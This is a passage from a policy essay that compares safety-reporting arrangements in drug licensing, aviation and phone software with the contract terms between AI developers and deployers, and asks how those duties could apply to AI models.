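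On 8 January 2025 Arm withdrew its notice. According to the Qualcomm statement in APH Networks' *Arm Drops Effort to Cancel Qualcomm's Chip-Licensing Deal*, Arm said it had "no current plan to terminate" the licence but reserved its rights. The notice concerned only Qualcomm's own licence, so Arm's claim against Nuvia continued, according to heise online's *ARM withdraws CPU complaint against Qualcomm, continues litigation against Nuvia*. In September 2025 the judge rejected that claim and the request for a new trial, and Arm said it would appeal.

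Nobody claimed that Qualcomm's processors were unsafe. Arm may have believed that Qualcomm was in breach, but the timing suggests that it also wanted to pressure Qualcomm. Arm's 60-day notice would have expired around 21 December, in the same month as the trial, and Qualcomm could not have redesigned its processors in that time. Qualcomm did not give in, and its revenue in the quarter it received the notice rose 17% to a record $11.7 billion.

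The long notice period helped Qualcomm because a jury had considered the main question before the company could lose its licence. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a deployer can lose access immediately and must then spend up to sixty days in informal talks before arbitration.

The case also shows why a deployer might distrust a supplier's safety warning. If the supplier can use the same power in a dispute over money, the deployer has to work out whether the issue is safety or money before deciding how much to reveal. A contract could reduce that doubt by giving safety suspensions their own procedure and barring both sides from renegotiating the price during one.

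### Drugs: one file of side effects for two companies

A company that develops a medicine often licenses another company to sell it in some countries. Patients and doctors there report side effects to the local seller, while the original company hears from patients elsewhere. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 50,000 and each company has 100,000 patients, each will see about two cases and may attribute them to chance. Together they will have about four, which may be enough to prompt a closer look.

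Companies that share a medicine therefore sign a safety data exchange agreement, also called a pharmacovigilance agreement. Pharmacovigilance means monitoring medicines for side effects. ProPharma's *Safety Data Exchange Agreements (SDEAs) and Pharmacovigilance Agreements (PVAs)* (2024) describes the agreement as a contract that sets out each party's safety tasks and responsibilities in detail.

The first modules of the EU's guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices came into force in July 2012, according to EMA's *GVP introductory cover note*. The drug industry association Medicines for Europe summarises the guidelines in *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023). By its summary, a company needs a pharmacovigilance agreement with any partner that directly or indirectly affects its safety monitoring, which can include a distributor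 or even the firm that hosts its computer systems.

#### Who keeps the database

One partner, often the company that developed the medicine, usually keeps a global safety database, and the other partner sends its reports there. DDReg Pharma, a consultancy that sells help with these agreements, advises partners to agree on who keeps the database, how often and in what format they exchange cases, and who removes duplicates. It also advises them to compare their records regularly to check that no reports are missing.

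Some agreements use more than one safety database. In a sample clause on Law Insider's *Safety Databases* page, the drug company Meda keeps a database for each licensed product in its own territory. Partners with separate databases still need a way to combine what they know.

The UK's medicines regulator listed a lack of detail in agreements among the deficiencies its inspectors may find when companies hire others to do their safety monitoring (MHRA, 2018). It expects contracts to state who owns the safety data and the original records, and it expects the company responsible for the medicine to maintain a complete database that the authorities can consult.

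OpenAI's standard agreement doesn't require OpenAI and its customers to keep a shared file of this kind.

#### Deadlines and regulators

The company with official permission to sell a medicine in a territory, known in Europe as the marketing authorisation holder, is responsible for reporting to the regulator there. It can pay a partner to do this, but the regulator still holds the company responsible if the partner reports late. European companies must report serious suspected side effects within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90 days.

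Under the US rule, 21 CFR 314.80, companies have 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious side effect that isn't on the medicine's label, wherever in the world it happened. A distributor named on the label may send its serious reports to the company that holds the approval instead of the FDA, but must do so within five days.

Because the partners face these legal deadlines, they set shorter ones for each other. Suppose a US company owns a medicine and a French company holds the European authorisation. On 1 March a doctor in Lyon tells the French company that a patient taking it has developed liver failure. The French company must report the case to the European authorities by 16 March. The safety agreement might also give it five days to tell the US company, which has its own duty to report to the FDA. The EU guidelines call for explicit procedures for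 these exchanges, including who reports what, so that the authorities don't receive the same case twice.

Neither company has to prove that the medicine caused the liver failure. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Under the US rule, a report isn't necessarily an admission that the medicine caused the harm. But if a company fails to make the required reports, the FDA may withdraw approval of the medicine.

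In the earlier reporting model, a penalty like this gives the company more to lose by staying silent, but no more to lose by reporting. Reporting still carries some risk, because enough reports of liver failure could lead the regulator to restrict the medicine. But a single report rarely has that effect, and the company can't lawfully avoid the risk by staying silent.

#### After the licence ends

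Side effects can still appear after two companies end a drug licence. A patient who took the last tablets sold under it may fall ill months later and call the company named on the box. DDReg Pharma therefore advises partners to agree in advance what will happen to the safety database if the licence ends. A careful agreement would also require the former partner to keep forwarding any reports it receives afterwards.

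Record-keeping rules for medicines help preserve evidence of safety problems. EU companies must keep a medicine's safety records for at least ten years after its authorisation ends, and the US rule requires companies to keep records of side effects for ten years. OpenAI's standard agreement normally requires OpenAI to delete a former customer's prompts and answers within thirty days. Keeping every conversation with a child for ten years would seriously invade the child's privacy, but the companies could remove names from the failed conversations and keep them long enough to investigate.

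### Aircraft: duties that stay with the design

An aircraft maker can't sell a new type of airliner in the US until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design and issued a type certificate. The certificate brings duties that continue after the sale. The main ones, according to FAA's *Continued Operational Safety*, are reporting failures and making maintenance instructions available to owners and others who must follow them.

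#### What the manufacturer must do

eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the government's online copy of the rules, lists 13 events that a manufacturer must report, including engine failures, fires caused by faulty equipment, and brake failures during operation. The manufacturer has 24 hours to report an event after determining that it has occurred. It must also report a defect that has left its factory if it determines that the defect could cause such an event. A company that builds an aircraft under another company's type certificate has the same duty.

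A deadline that starts when a company "determines" that there is a problem gives it little reason to reach that conclusion quickly. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that its engineers had discovered in 2017 that a cockpit warning did not work on many 737 MAX aircraft. The company had concluded that the fault did not affect safety, and it told airlines and the FAA only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018.

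Once an investigation shows that a design is unsafe, the maker must give the FAA, on request, its findings and proposed fix. If existing aircraft need a repair, the maker must also send the FAA the data for an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair every affected aircraft. FoloToy's audit of its bear, by contrast, didn't oblige any other toy maker to check its own products.

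eCFR's *Instructions for continued airworthiness and manufacturer's maintenance manuals having airworthiness limitations sections* requires the maker to give each new aircraft's owner a full set of maintenance instructions and to make later changes available to anyone the rules require to follow them. An airline that buys the aircraft second-hand can therefore get the changes even if it has no contract with the maker.

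The FAA can also add duties for designs it has already approved. A 2001 rule required companies to review the fuel tanks of large turbine-powered airliners for ignition risks, including on designs approved as far back as 1958. Companies with approved modifications to another maker's fuel tanks had to review those modifications too. An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer to check its older models, and a toy maker to check its filters, when someone finds a new way for long conversations to go wrong.

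#### What the airline must do

Airlines have a separate list of 17 kinds of failure they must report, from smoke in the cabin to cracks in the structure. They must also report anything else that, in their opinion, has endangered or may endanger an aircraft. The rule, reproduced in the FAA's *Service difficulty reports*, gives them 96 hours after the end of each 24-hour period to submit the reports for that period.

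The report includes the apparent cause and what the airline did with the faulty part, such as sending it to the manufacturer. If the airline doesn't know the cause yet, it must still report on time and add the missing information later. This rule is useful for AI failures because a toy maker may need weeks to find out whether its instructions or the model caused a dangerous answer.

These reports go to the FAA, but a newer rule also requires the companies to warn each other. Under eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, a company that identifies a hazard must notify any company that contributes to the safety of its products or services and could, to its knowledge, address the hazard. The recipient must have a process for investigating the warning. Airlines already operating under safety management systems had to comply by May 2025, and existing aircraft makers have until May 2027. OpenAI's standard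 agreement contains no duty of this kind. If the duty applied to talking toys, the toy maker would have to tell OpenAI about the bear's advice, and OpenAI would have to tell toy makers about a weakness in its model that they could work around.

#### Faults in a combination of parts

Aviation regulators also require companies to monitor failures that depend on how their products work together. Twin-engine airliners may fly routes far from the nearest suitable airport only if their engines are very reliable. The aircraft maker and the engine maker must both report each month how often engines shut down in flight, for each combination of aircraft and engine. The FAA may allow quarterly reports for a reliable combination. Each maker must investigate the shutdowns that its own design caused.

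For aircraft approved to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, the target is at most one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours. The makers must give airlines the service information they need to meet this target.

A toy maker and a developer could set a similar target for each combination of toy and model. If 10,000 bears each talked for an hour a day, they would talk for 70,000 hours a week. A limit of one dangerous answer in 50,000 hours would allow about 1.4 a week across all the bears, and a higher rate would oblige both companies to investigate. The limit would need an exception for severe failures, because a toy maker shouldn't wait for a second case before acting on an answer that could kill a child.

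### How pilots can report their own mistakes

Pilots can lose their licences for breaking the rules, so they have a reason to hide mistakes. The FAA has encouraged them to report since 1975. It arranged for another agency, NASA, to receive the raw reports and keep the people involved anonymous, because it judged that this would make pilots more forthcoming, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

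In this scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who has flown into restricted airspace by mistake describes what happened on a NASA form. NASA stamps the section with the pilot's name and returns that section as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. It removes details that could identify anyone and passes on information about urgent hazards. Mechanics, air traffic controllers and cabin crew can report the same way. NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

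The FAA doesn't ask for the reports, and a regulation forbids it to use them to punish the people involved. It can still learn of the mistake in another way, for example from radar records, and bring a case. It may then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
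- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached. The waiver of penalties is also less secure than the ban on using reports, because the FAA sets it out in a guidance document that lacks the force of law.

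This arrangement protects people, while airlines and repair stations have a separate voluntary disclosure programme, in which they report a violation and the steps they are taking to correct it, according to Air Facts Journal. In 2021 the FAA stopped requiring formal administrative action, such as a warning notice, for every disclosure it accepted (*Aviation Safety Action Program*, 2021). The voluntary disclosure programme is the better model for deployers, because a company can commit to a repair and show that it has carried it out.

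A developer could make a similar promise in its contract. It wouldn't suspend all service to a deployer that reported an accidental failure within ten days of discovering it and hadn't recently broken the rules. FoloToy could have used such a clause if it had found Kumma's faults before PIRG did, because PIRG's test conversations hurt nobody.

A developer that copied the exception for accidents, though, would also need to make reports of injuries compulsory. Pilots and airlines have to report accidents under other rules, so the FAA doesn't need to offer leniency to learn about them. A toy maker in the US generally has no duty to tell the developer that a child has been burned. If the developer's promise of leniency excluded injuries, the toy maker would have the most reason to hide those failures.

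### The terms side by side

The table compares these arrangements with only one developer's terms, OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025. The Android column is based on 2018 news reports, so the full contract may contain more terms.

| | Android contract, 2018 | Shared medicines | US airliners | OpenAI's standard agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | A flaw that Google has identified, which the phone maker must fix | A suspected side effect | Listed failures and other hazards | Unauthorised access to the account or service |
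| Who must receive a report | No reporting duty made public | The partner and the regulator | The FAA, and companies that could address a hazard | OpenAI |
| Sanction | Google may refuse to approve future phones | The FDA may withdraw approval if a company doesn't report | The FAA may impose fines or suspend certificates | OpenAI may suspend access, and may terminate after 30 days for an uncured material breach |
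| Protection for reporting | None made public | In the US, a report isn't necessarily an admission that the medicine caused harm | No fine or licence suspension for some accidental violations reported to NASA | None |
| Duties after the contract ends | None made public | Records kept for years; the agreement should settle the fate of the database | Failure reports and maintenance instructions continue because they don't depend on a sales contract | Payment, indemnities and similar terms, with no general duty to help investigate |

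Regulators impose the drug and aircraft duties, so those duties last whatever the companies put in their contract. The Android terms bound a phone maker only as long as it wanted Google's apps. An AI developer and a deployer could agree privately to most of the drug and aircraft duties, but either could drop them when the contract came up for renewal.

### Does the analogy hold for AI models?

#### Who receives the report

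A deployer that reports a safety problem to its developer is telling a company that can cut off its access and may also sell a rival product. Drug companies report to a regulator that doesn't sell medicines. The FAA doesn't sell flights either, but it thought pilots would report more freely to NASA because the FAA could punish them. Deployers have a stronger reason than pilots to want a neutral recipient, since a developer has commercial interests as well as the power to punish.

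A neutral recipient would be less useful for repairs than for spotting hazards. NASA can remove identifying details from a pilot's report and still warn others about a confusing runway sign. But to repair a model, the developer usually needs details that may identify the deployer, as with reports sent through FLARE-AI. The recipient could send an anonymous version to other deployers and give the developer the full report, on condition that the developer doesn't use it for enforcement.

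#### Products that change

Tablets of the same medicine are chemically almost identical from year to year, so when several patients react badly, investigators can assume they took the same thing. An aircraft maker needs approval to change a certified design, but an AI developer may change a hosted model or its filters without any outside approval. Two identical complaints made a month apart may therefore be about different systems, so every report would need to include the date and the model version.

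Phones are a closer match, since their software also changes every month and Google still set deadlines. But a security patch usually fixes one flaw without changing the rest of the phone, while retraining a model can change how it answers unrelated questions. A toy maker that had to install a new version within 90 days might stop its bear talking about matches but find that it now frightened children at bedtime. The terms should therefore require the deployer to test the new version and either install it or block the dangerous behaviour another way before the deadline.

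#### Failures that depend on use

Aviation's lists work because an engine failure is a failure on any aircraft. The same answer from a model can be dangerous in one product and useful in another, so a developer can't write one list for all of them. The developer could ask each deployer to write a list when building its product. For a toy, the list might include sexual content, instructions for dangerous acts and encouragement to keep secrets from parents.

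Drug reporting is better suited to failures that nobody predicted. A medicine's effects also depend on how it is used. A dose that is safe for an adult may harm a child or react with another medicine. Companies collect reports of suspected reactions without first deciding whether the medicine, the dose or the patient's illness caused them. A toy maker could likewise report a suspected harmful conversation before its cause is known.

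But deployers would need some limit on what they report. A patient takes a few tablets a day, and the most important side effects usually lead to a doctor's visit. A chatbot may give thousands of answers an hour, some of them odd but harmless, and people may provoke bad answers for fun. If deployers reported every odd or bad answer, the important reports would be hard to find. In the federal version of its agreement, OpenAI limits reporting by asking agencies to report only "notable spikes" in severe abuse.

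One aviation exception would be risky to copy for AI. Manufacturers don't have to report failures they determine resulted from improper maintenance or use. Airlines follow detailed, approved maintenance instructions, so investigators can often tell whether a mechanic ignored them. AI developers' policies are much broader. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, so under such a rule it could have classed everything Kumma said to a small child as improper use and reported nothing.

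#### Partners that compete

Competitors sometimes share safety information. Google sells its own Pixel phones and still supplies security fixes to rival makers. Drug companies that compete on other products exchange safety reports on the one they share. But rivals can use Google's fixes without revealing how their next phones work, and a report of liver failure contains little that would help a competitor make a better medicine. The record of a failed session in a coding tool, however, may include the instructions that make the tool worth buying.

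Drug industry partners exchange a standard case report, and each keeps its original records for inspectors to examine if necessary. A coding company could similarly send its model supplier the failed request and answer, and keep its full instructions for an independent engineer to inspect. If the fault appeared only with those instructions, the engineer could run the test and tell the supplier which behaviour to correct. This would take longer than a direct exchange, so the coding company would still need a way to contain the fault in the meantime.
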